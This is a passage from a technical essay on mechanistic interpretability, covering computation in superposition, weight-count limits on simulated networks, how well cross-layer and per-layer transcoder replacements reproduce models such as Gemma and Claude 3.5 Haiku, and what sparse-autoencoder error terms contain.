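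Adler and Shavit prove that any architecture whose weights can be set to perform an arbitrary rewiring, or an arbitrary list of m′ ANDs, needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits of weights, even if it may make mistakes on some inputs. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and a layer of n neurons has n² weights, then n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, the minimum is about 4,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons, or 20,000 in this example, to do these tasks without error on inputs with at most two features present.

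This limit doesn't apply to the network of Hänni and colleagues, which computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons, because its task is different, as Shi and colleagues explain. Adler and Shavit's network must be able to compute any list of ANDs, so its weights have to specify which list. Computing all pairs is a single fixed function, so the weights don't need to specify a list. A small network can therefore simulate an enormous one if the enormous one is regular enough to have a short description.

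### Fitting whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks. They embed T small networks with n weights each in one larger network, where any input uses only k of the small networks. The larger network represents each small neuron with several of its own neurons, which it also uses for other small networks, and averaging over them removes most of the interference. The larger network needs about kTn weights, up to logarithmic factors. Bushnaq and Mendel write that "there is no superposition in parameter space", meaning that a network can't perform more independent operations than it has weights, even though it can have more features than dimensions.

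This construction also allows a kind of simulated network that the 2022 hypothesis doesn't describe. Each small network must be used rarely, but the activations inside it can be dense, and no single unit has to represent one thing. A model could then be simulating many small dense circuits, which a dictionary of individually sparse features would describe badly.

Some of the 2024 mathematics was wrong because the errors grow too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected version. If each circuit is d neurons wide, the large network is D neurons wide and z circuits are active at a time, then about D²/(z²d²) circuits fit, again up to logarithmic factors. If the network only had to store the circuits' activations, without computing with them, the number that fit would grow exponentially with D.

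The corrected analysis also follows the error through the layers. At layer 1, the active circuits spill a little into the inactive ones, because they share neurons. At layer 2, the spill flows back into the active circuits. It flows through the weights of all T circuits, since weights don't go away when a circuit is inactive. From then on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is about

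√((l − 1)zT) × d/D

where the signal has size 1. Without any suppression, the error would instead be multiplied by about √(Td/D) at every layer. The construction avoids this by keeping neurons that serve only inactive circuits in the flat part of the ReLU, where small disturbances have no effect.

In a network with 21 neurons per layer, each weight matrix has 21 × 21 = 441 entries, just under seven for each of 64 circuits. Circuits two neurons wide need four weights each per layer, or 256 in total, so they fit by this count, even though together they have about six times as many neurons per layer as the network. Circuits three neurons wide need 576 weights and don't fit, however rarely the network uses them. Noise also limits how many circuits fit. With one two-neuron circuit active at a time, the formula gives an error of 8 × 2/21 = 0.76 at layer 2, which is almost as large as the signal.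 For circuits one neuron wide, the error is 0.38. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that noise would limit a network this small well before the circuits used up its weights.

### What training finds

Proofs and hand-made constructions show what weights could do, but the hypothesized larger network would have to come out of training. The dispute mentioned earlier, about 50 neurons that have to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, is about this difference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced the task as "compressed computation".

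The linear mixture that Bhagat and colleagues found in the target came from the network's residual connection and fixed random embedding, which change the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps between the embedding directions. Shi and colleagues report that even a network first trained with the mixture lost its advantage when they trained it further without the mixture. They also report that the trained weights had concentrated on the 50 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. So the network seems to have benefited from fitting the linear part of the target, which requires no computation in superposition, although the full mechanism is still unexplained.

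The network that learned the task without the mixture, using a fourth-power loss, is better evidence. It assigns each feature a few neurons, which resemble the random subsets in the AND construction. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output moved to the other feature in every pair they tested. Networks with hand-designed lists of each feature's neurons had a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that handles half the features. However, the trained network's outputs have only about 81 percent of their proper strength, and it has only one layer.

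Training doesn't always produce such short lists of neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model for the all-pairs AND task in which the readouts combine nearly all the neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar pattern, and the learned weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Depth may matter. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions a preliminary experiment in which one-layer networks connected circuits to small sets of neurons only after the experimenter added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer receives. If that result holds up, one-layer toy models lack one of the main pressures that would shape computation in superposition in a language model.

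### Counting the weights of a replacement

According to the theory, a model can compute with many more features than it has neurons, but it can perform only about as many independent operations as it has weights.

Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, has 26 layers, a residual stream of 2,304 numbers and 2.6 billion weights. A CLT for it might have 2 million features, spread evenly over the layers. Each feature would have one encoder vector of 2,304 weights and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors of the same length, because features at later layers write to fewer layers.

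| | Weights | Multiple of Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 1 |
| Its MLPs alone | 1.7 billion | 0.6 |
| CLT encoders: 2 million × 2,304 | 4.6 billion | 1.8 |
| CLT decoders: 2 million × 13.5 × 2,304 | 62 billion | 24 |
| CLT in total | 67 billion | 26 |
| PLT with 2 million features | 9.2 billion | 3.5 |

The compute needed for training gives a check on the total. Using a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. For 1 billion tokens, this comes to 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10²⁰ for a CLT of this kind, so the count is about right. This much compute is also why groups outside Anthropic have mostly worked with small models or with transcoders that write to a single layer.

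The replacement's size is feasible in the sense that it has more features than the model has neurons, but fewer than the model could compute with. Its two million features are about 77,000 per layer, while each of Gemma's MLPs has 9,216 neurons. For that many neurons, Adler and Shavit's limit is about 6 million features per layer if we ignore the constants.

But the limit assumes very simple features, each the AND of two others. The CLT uses about 33,000 weights per feature, while the original model has only about 1,300 per feature, including its attention and vocabulary weights.

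### Can a model hold a network with more weights than its own?

Gemma's weights usually have 16 bits each, or about 42 billion bits in total. A network with 67 billion independent weights would not fit into that many bits, even at one bit per weight, so the CLT's weights can't all be independent facts about the original model.

The hypothesized network consists of features and the connections between them, not encoder and decoder vectors. Even counting only connections within a token, the 2 million features allow about 1.9 trillion connections from a feature at one layer to a feature at a later one. That is more than 700 times the number of Gemma's weights, so the model can't contain an independently chosen strength for each connection.

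Gemma's weights could store a list of the connections that exist. Each entry would need about 20 bits to identify the earlier feature and perhaps 4 bits for the strength. Gemma's 42 billion bits could hold 1.7 billion entries, or about 870 per feature, which is less than one in a thousand of the possible connections. This estimate is generous because it leaves nothing for attention or the vocabulary and assumes that training uses every bit. If only 2 of the 16 bits in each weight were usable, there would be room for about 110 connections per feature.

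If Gemma simulates a network of 2 million features, the CLT must be a very inefficient way to represent it, and the network's own connections must be either few or highly repetitive. The claim that connections are sparse is then a necessary part of the hypothesis. One could try to avoid this conclusion in several ways.

The decoders may share structure, since a CLT feature that replaces a series of near-copies may write almost the same vector to each layer. If all of a feature's decoder vectors were multiples of one vector, the CLT would shrink from 67 billion weights to a little over 9 billion. That is still 3.5 times the size of the model, so repetition across layers would explain most of the excess but not all. The rest could be eliminated if the vectors had short descriptions. In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, a feature amounts to a list of 5 to 7 neurons. If a CLT's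 encoder and decoder vectors were combinations of a few of the original neurons' weight vectors, a few dozen numbers per feature might be enough. This reply seems right, but it supports the argument, because the CLT's weight count would then greatly overstate the size of the simulated network.

Many weights may also never matter on real text. Only a few hundred of the 2 million features are active on a token, so most pairs of features are rarely active together, and the weight between them can take almost any value without affecting a prediction. The model doesn't have to specify these values, which is a good reason not to read the CLT's full table of connections as a list of what the model does. This doesn't allow the simulated network to be densely connected, however, because a connection that never has any effect is not part of what the model computes.

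The all-pairs AND task raises a more serious objection. The counting argument limits only independent connections, and a regular network can have far more connections than its description has bits. Suppose a model handles 10,000 names with one general rule. A network with a separate feature for each name would need 10,000 sets of connections to represent that rule, but the model needs weights for only one set. So the count can't exclude a very large, densely connected network that repeats a modest number of patterns. But the shared rule would then describe the model better than the large network, which wouldn't show that all of those connections come from the same weights.

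The extra weights of a CLT could also get their content from the training text, since a CLT learns from a billion tokens of text as well as from the model's activations on them. With 26 times as many weights as the model, it has room for solutions that the model doesn't use, such as a feature that memorizes the MLP outputs for one frequent phrase even though the model computes them from general-purpose parts. A CLT that did this could still have a low reconstruction error.

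## How much of the model's behavior does the replacement reproduce?

The most direct test of a full replacement model is to run it on text and compare its predictions with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their 18-layer research model and measured how often the two models had the same most likely next token (top-1 agreement). With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the two models agreed on 50 percent of the prompts.

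### What the 50 percent covers

The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, each cut off before a randomly chosen token. One stops at "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Ameisen and colleagues kept a passage only if the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence.

The limit on confidence removes tokens that are easy to guess, such as the end of a long word. A replacement would match most of these, so leaving them out makes the test harder. Leaving out the original's mistakes probably makes it easier, because a replacement that has learned enough about English can predict the correct token from the text without following the original's steps. To match a mistake, it usually has to go wrong in the same way.

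Suppose that out of 100 tokens the original gets 30 right with high confidence, 25 right with less confidence, and 45 wrong. The 50 percent figure covers only the 25 it gets right with less confidence. Overall agreement could be anywhere from 12.5 to 87.5 percent, depending on the other 75 tokens, though it is probably well above the lower end because 30 of them are easy.

The same CLT looks better when measured layer by layer. Its normalized reconstruction error (the error relative to the size of the outputs) averages about 11.5 percent. Its L0, the average number of features active per token, is 88, or about five for each of the 17 layers it replaces. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three times as many features, 30 million, but an error of 21.7 percent and an L0 of 235.

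If the 11.5 percent error compares squared lengths, as is usual, the error vector is about a third as long as the MLP output, since √0.115 ≈ 0.34. For Haiku, it is almost half as long. The errors fell as the CLTs grew. L0 stayed roughly the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku, although the larger CLTs also trained for longer.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs with PLTs that had the same total number of features. The CLTs matched the original model's next token more often and did better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of feature interpretability. But a CLT for this model has about five times as many weights as a PLT with the same number of features. With equal training compute, the CLTs were better on some measures and about the same on others.

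Another baseline uses the original model's own neurons, with every activation below some threshold set to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than this, whatever the threshold. If a few strongly active neurons had been enough, the original layer would already be a sparse network, and there would be little reason to hypothesize a larger one. The comparison is not very demanding, though, because the transcoders are trained to match the MLP outputs, while the remaining neurons keep their original weights and can't compensate for the ones set to zero.

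### Why small errors add up

When the three-feature CLT from earlier takes the original model's activations as inputs, its squared error is 4 percent of the squared length of the MLP output at layer 1 and about 1 percent at layer 2. Both are far below 11.5 percent, but the full replacement still gets the answer wrong.

Some of the damage comes from the two errors adding up in the final stream, which turns the original's lead of 0.5 for "yes" into a lead of 0.5 for "no". The rest comes from the replacement taking its own stream as input, which raises the squared error at layer 2 from 0.25 to 1.25 and the lead for "no" from 0.5 to 1.5.

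In general, let δₖ be the difference between the replacement's stream and the original's before layer k. Then

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + (new error at layer k) + (response of layer k to δₖ)

The replacement model's residual stream can differ from the original's after each layer for three reasons. Differences from earlier layers carry over because layers only add to the stream. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds a new error, which it would make even with the right inputs. Features and attention heads also respond to a stream that already differs from the original's, so an error at one layer can change which earlier tokens a later head attends to.

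How much the difference grows depends on how the errors line up and how later layers respond to them. Suppose each of 17 layers adds a new error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and later layers don't respond to them, the final difference has a length of about √17 ≈ 4. If they all point the same way, the length is 17. If each layer also adds a fifth of the existing difference in the same direction, the length is about 106.

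Errors can also shrink or disappear. Feature B in the example scored 0.5 and has a threshold of 1, so a small error in its input has no effect. The constructions for computing in superposition rely on this kind of suppression. If the original model also suppresses interference this way, its layers should tolerate replacement errors that resemble interference. The 50 percent result suggests that many of the CLT's errors are too large for this, or point in directions that later layers respond to. So this CLT is not a near copy of a sparse network that the original simulates, though a better one might be.

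### Other ways to compare predictions

Top-1 agreement treats every change of the leading token alike. When the original gives one token 40 percent and another 35 percent, a slight error can swap them. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the replacement gives it q(t), then

KL = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

which is zero only if the two agree on every token. In the following made-up cases, there are three possible tokens.

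| Original | Replacement | Same top token? | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 | No | 0.004 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Yes | 0.55 |

Top-1 agreement counts only the first case as a failure, although the KL divergence is more than a hundred times larger in the second.

The cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the text, as the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually report how much the loss rises when they substitute the replacement for the original model. If the original's probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies of the next token, this rise would equal the average KL divergence. Otherwise the two can differ, because a replacement that corrects one of the original's mistakes lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence.

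A rise of 0.1 in the loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much training it took to lower the loss by that amount. Some researchers therefore report the pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original model's training compute at which its loss equaled the replacement's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a four-layer language model whose final loss is 2.71. A loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82 percent of its training compute, 2.84 to 27 percent, and 3.02 to 8 percent. The percentages fall quickly because the last small improvements in loss take most of the training.

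The best-known figure on this scale dates from 2024, when researchers replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features. Bushnaq and colleagues report that GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as it had after 10 percent of its pretraining compute. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and the SAE copies activations without replacing any computation. Few groups have reported this measure since, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparing it across models assumes the models used their training compute about equally well.

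### Changing how the transcoders get their inputs

Training a replacement directly on these measures seems like an obvious improvement, and Bushnaq and colleagues did this for their four-layer model. They trained PLTs and CLTs end to end, adjusting them to bring the final predictions close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, rather than to match each MLP's output. They then evaluated the results under three protocols.

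With clean input, each encoder reads the original model's residual stream, while with error propagation it reads the replacement's own, as in the 50 percent test. Single-layer replacement swaps out one MLP at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

If each transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, the stream would not change and all three protocols would give the original's predictions. A close copy should therefore score similarly on all three. An imperfect copy should do somewhat worse under error propagation, because its errors accumulate, but it should not get much worse when it receives the correct inputs.

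The end-to-end transcoders did get much worse. The table shows how much the PLTs raised the cross-entropy loss when they replaced all four MLPs.

| How the PLTs were trained | Evaluated with clean input | Evaluated with error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error propagation | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The CLTs showed the same pattern. The original model has a loss of 2.71, so it gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7 percent (the geometric mean). Raising the loss by 0.18 lowers this probability to 5.6 percent, and raising it by 2.9 to 3.5 lowers it to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent.

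Bushnaq and colleagues explain the second row as compensation. A PLT trained with error propagation learns both to reproduce its MLP's output and to cancel the systematic errors of the PLTs before it. When its inputs are correct, this correction introduces an error. A similar weakness could explain the first row. In training on clean input, no encoder depends on what the earlier transcoders wrote, so the loss constrains only the combined effect of the transcoders' outputs on the predictions. One transcoder can then produce part of another's output, which causes errors once later transcoders have to read what the earlier ones wrote.

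PLTs trained one layer at a time were the most robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. The three protocols can also give similar results in practice, as they did for a method from the same group that splits up the model's own weights.

This makes the 50 percent result more credible than a higher figure from end-to-end training would be. Training each layer separately on clean inputs doesn't reward it for compensating for another layer's errors, and Ameisen and colleagues then tested their CLT with errors propagating between layers. The GPT-2 transcoders came closer to the original model's predictions after further training on KL divergence, but this may be partly because their layers learned to compensate for each other's errors. That would fit with their lower replacement score.

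### Why a newer replacement reports 98.7 percent

Much recent work uses transcoders that other groups have released. The PLTs that Hanna and Ameisen released for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer, or about 4.6 million in total for the smallest model. In 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, an open collection that includes transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* to study how language models save, update and retrieve facts about a user. They report that the replacement for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model gives the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The figure for their other Qwen replacements is 97.3 or 98.7 percent. They list no such figures for the Gemma models.

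Both replacements swap out all the MLPs and keep the original attention heads, so the difference from 50 percent doesn't come from replacing fewer parts. One might expect the Qwen replacement to do worse, because it uses PLTs and the model has 28 layers.

The prompts are very different, however. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks and compared one next token per prompt, so the average of 98.7 percent corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. All prompts follow fixed templates and end partway through a structured reply. In one task, the model must choose between adding, updating, deleting or leaving a stored fact, so only four continuations make sense. The next token is probably much less uncertain in such prompts than at a random position in the Pile, and the 80 percent limit of Ameisen and colleagues might have excluded many of them.

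It is also unclear whether errors could accumulate. Mao and colleagues trace circuits with a local replacement model, and they do not say whether they removed its error terms when they measured agreement. If they kept the terms, near-perfect agreement would be automatic, and the few mismatches could come from rounding in their low-precision arithmetic.

Two details point in that direction. The average KL divergence is between 0.0004 and 0.0026, while the GPT-2 transcoders still had 0.20 after further training. The sparser transcoders, used for the smallest and largest Qwen models, also scored as well as or slightly better than the less sparse ones. Sparser transcoders usually reconstruct less accurately, but their accuracy wouldn't matter if error terms were included. Neither detail is conclusive, since the prompts and models differ.

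Mao and colleagues found no sign of circuits for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they argue that 98.7 percent agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. It would not rule them out if the agreement was measured with error terms in place. Until someone runs the Qwen replacement on its own outputs and on ordinary text, its 98.7 percent can't be compared with the 18-layer model's 50 percent.

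### Agreement on the original's mistakes

Even without error terms, high agreement with the original model would mean little if the original is nearly always right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for circuits made of a model's own parts, without transcoders. Researchers keep a small set of attention heads, or of connections between components, and replace the contributions of the rest, for example with their averages.

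The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to" with the name that appears only once. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-2 Small choose between the two names, and it chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They then measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. The overall figures below combine these two rates using the model's error rate.

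| | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit found by hand (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC, an automated search (402 connections) | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG, an automated search (6,498 connections) | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning, an automated search (about 260 connections) | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always choosing the name that appears once | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

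The last row is not from the paper, but it follows from the definition of the task. A one-line rule with no neural network agrees with GPT-2 more often than any of the circuits do. The goal of the automated searches was to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, but they reproduced fewer than half of those mistakes.

Part of the gap arises because a model's mistakes tend to be made by small margins, so a small difference can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers that the model had given by similar margins, the gap narrowed on several question-answering tasks but persisted for all the name-completion circuits. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, one circuit showed no such gap, reproducing 69 percent of the mistakes and 66 percent of the correct answers.

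The mistakes that the hand-found circuit failed to reproduce were not random. Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs to the circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement with the model's mistakes from 14 to 75 percent and lowered its agreement with the model's correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached a median of 29 percent on mistakes. Some of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. When the added heads received information from a sentence about a "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered mistakes.

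A replacement model that agrees closely with the original on correct answers could still leave out computations that cause the original's mistakes, so testing it on those mistakes would be informative. But a low score would be ambiguous under the 2022 hypothesis that the original simulates a larger sparse network. If interference causes some of the original's mistakes, a perfect copy of the larger network would not make them, because it has no interference. When an irrelevant object changes which name the model picks, the cause could be interference or an association the model learned from its training text.

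That ambiguity doesn't account for the 50 percent result. Ameisen and colleagues counted only prompts that the original answered correctly, so every mismatch is an error by the replacement, and removing interference should not cause such errors. The rises in cross-entropy loss also suggest that replacements introduce errors. A cleaner version of the network inside GPT-4 or the four-layer model should predict text at least as well as the original, but the sparse replacements measured so far predict it worse.

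## What is in the part that the replacement misses?

The 2022 hypothesis predicts a gap between the replacement and the original. If the original model is a sparse network plus interference, even an exact copy of the sparse network won't match the original exactly, because the copy lacks the interference. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether it contains interference or something that the model computes and the replacement doesn't.

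In the pentagon, when features 1 and 3 are active, the activation vector is exactly the sum of their two directions. Anyone who knew the five directions and the two activations could rebuild the vector without error, although the directions overlap. The error arises when the network reads the features back and gets feature 2. So overlap alone leaves nothing unexplained in the stored activations, but it makes a layer's output differ from what the sparse network would compute, and the layer adds this difference to the stream. A transcoder's error could contain interference directly, while the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could contain only the interference that earlier layers wrote into the stream.

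### How noise would differ from missing computation

If a dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, a linear map can predict the part of the leftover due to that feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. Interference is also a fixed function of the input, but a linear map should predict it poorly, because a layer's nonlinear functions suppress most of it and the rest comes from particular combinations of active features. This test does not cleanly separate missing features from interference, because interference that a layer fails to suppress can be almost linear in the activations.

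A second test is to widen the dictionary. A larger dictionary can learn the missing features, but it can't remove interference, except by memorizing frequent combinations of features. If only interference remained, the error would stop falling once the dictionary had every feature.

One can also remove the leftover and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If the leftover is interference, removing it should do little harm on average and might even help. It could make predictions slightly worse, because trained networks may contain neurons that cancel interference, like the one in the absolute-value network that pushes an output down. Without the interference, such a neuron's correction introduces an error.

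| Content of the leftover | Does a linear map predict it? | Does it shrink with width? | Do predictions suffer without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | Poorly, after suppression | Not once the dictionary has every feature | Hardly |
| Features the dictionary lacks | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Dense structure | Partly | Slowly or not at all | Yes, if the model uses it |
| Mistakes of the replacement | Poorly | Perhaps | Yes |

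The error term has to undo the replacement's own mistakes, which aren't part of the original model. For example, the dictionary may give a feature the wrong strength.

### Error nodes and two scores

Dunefsky and colleagues took the idea of error nodes from Marks and colleagues, who had used them in circuits made of SAE features. Error nodes have no inputs in an attribution graph, so one can measure how much of the influence on the output starts at them.

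To do this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The matrix A contains these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then gives the influence over two steps, A³ over three, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model.

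As an example, take an output that gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error. The feature gets 0.6 from the prompt and 0.4 from another error. Over two steps, the prompt's influence on the output is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the influence of the feature's error is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. No path is longer than two steps, so the output's row of B is

| Source | Feature | Prompt | Output's error | Feature's error |
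| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence on the output | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from errors. Here it is 0.42, and the other 0.58 comes from the two errors.

The completeness score measures how much of each node's input comes from features or the prompt, and weights each node by its influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and gets 0.7 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has weight 0.7 and gets 0.6. The score is

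(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.66

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. The edge from the feature to the output counts in full, even though part of the feature's input is unexplained.

Both scores ignore whether effects are positive or negative, so they can be high even when the errors determine the answer. In the earlier example of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with three features, only the errors turn the answer from "no" to "yes". Yet the graph has a replacement score of 0.79 and a completeness score of 0.88 when the output node is the lead of "yes" over "no".

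### What the published scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt, using dictionaries of 10 million features for the 18-layer model.

| | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT (per-layer transcoder) | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On this prompt, 39 percent of the influence in the CLT's graph starts at errors. These numbers come from a single prompt. Over a set of ordinary text prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores most, and that adding features gave large but diminishing returns.

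The two completeness scores are almost equal, so individual steps are about equally well explained. Shi and colleagues suggest that the replacement scores differ because shorter paths have fewer chances to include an error. A rough calculation supports this. If about 80 percent of the input at each step comes from non-error nodes, a path of 2.3 steps avoids errors with a weight of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60. With 78 percent and 3.7 steps, the weight is 0.40. These are close to the published replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and the agreement is probably partly luck. Most of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from skipping steps. If the original model does take those steps, a higher replacement score does not mean that the CLT explains more of the model's computation.

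The replacement score also depends on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token. The best design had only 360 active features per token, and it beat a per-layer design with the same number of active features by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness.

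*CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. These CLTs leave 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The 18-layer model's CLT had a smaller average error, about 11.5 percent, but a lower replacement score of 0.61 on its example prompt. Different prompts could account for this. One of the GPT-2 examples, "The opposite of 'large' is", scores 0.77 and is presumably easier to explain than most text.

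Readers usually see a pruned graph, which explains less than the full one. If the removed nodes count as errors, one graph for an acronym prompt has a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by default, and 0.58 with 27. Scores on Neuronpedia, a public platform for such graphs, differ because they count only features that somebody has put into groups, according to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

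### A refusal that the features don't explain

In some graphs, the errors hide the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malicious software, and the model refused. Features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what activated those features.

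This leftover seems unlikely to be interference. The model responded to something in those words, whether it decoded the request or just reacted to the odd spelling, and the errors contain whatever it computed from them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the CLT saw little text like this in training and would be expected to do badly on it. That explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, because the larger network could have features for scrambled text that this CLT never learned.

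Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they stress that this is hard to quantify. The failures are due partly to errors and partly to the graphs leaving out how the model decides where to attend.

When the CLT lacks a feature, the model can also appear to skip a step that it performs. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has features for a rhyming word active before it writes the line that ends with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the CLT lacks features for the planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan ahead, and the graphs don't show which.

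### Dark matter in sparse autoencoders

Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter, but they measure it in different ways. Shi and colleagues distinguish unexplained activation variance, influence that passes through error nodes, and the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. These measures can't be converted into one another. The most detailed study of what the unexplained part contains is about activation variance in SAEs.

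Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors h from ordinary text and computed each SAE's error, h − ĥ. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error from h and tested it on held-out vectors.

The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and less for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active features. It would have explained almost none if the errors were noise unrelated to the activations. The map also did more than lengthen the SAE reconstructions, which tend to be too short, by about 10 percent here. If it had only lengthened them, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as h, but their cosine similarity with h was only about 0.5.

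The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with another linear readout of h explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Engels and colleagues argue that this is expected if the error consists mostly of sparse features that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose the error is made up of two features along perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for u and 3 for v. When both are present, the error is 2u + 3v and its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. Its dot product with the fixed vector 2u + 3v is also 13. The two numbers also agree when one or both features are absent, so a linear readout gives the squared length exactly. If the directions overlap or the strengths vary, the readout is only approximate.

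Shi and colleagues caution that the figures of 15 to 72 percent for predicting the error vector are averages over coordinates, which can differ a lot from the share of the total variance explained. If one coordinate of the error has variance 9 and the map explains 10 percent of it, and another has variance 1 and the map explains 90 percent, the average is 50 percent. But the map explains only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18 percent. So the abstract's claim that one can linearly predict "about half" of the error vector may not mean half of its total variance. Shi and colleagues also caution that even an error that one can predict well need not consist of interpretable features.

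### What remains as dictionaries grow

Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that the linear map predicts and a remainder. In SAEs with about 60 active features, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs got wider. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the remainder stayed about the same across several orders of magnitude of width, though it fell somewhat in some other layers. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well.

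Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the remainder and on the predictable part. The SAE for the remainder left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the remainder contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

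They model the error as the sum of three terms: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component of the activations, and mistakes that the SAE introduces. They suspect that the remainder consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. To check whether their method can tell these terms apart, they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of a model's activations, so that they knew every feature in them. They hid some of the features and added random noise, either to the activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstructions, to imitate mistakes. The estimates correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the mistakes. The method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so it works only if a model's real features are arranged much like the features of an SAE.

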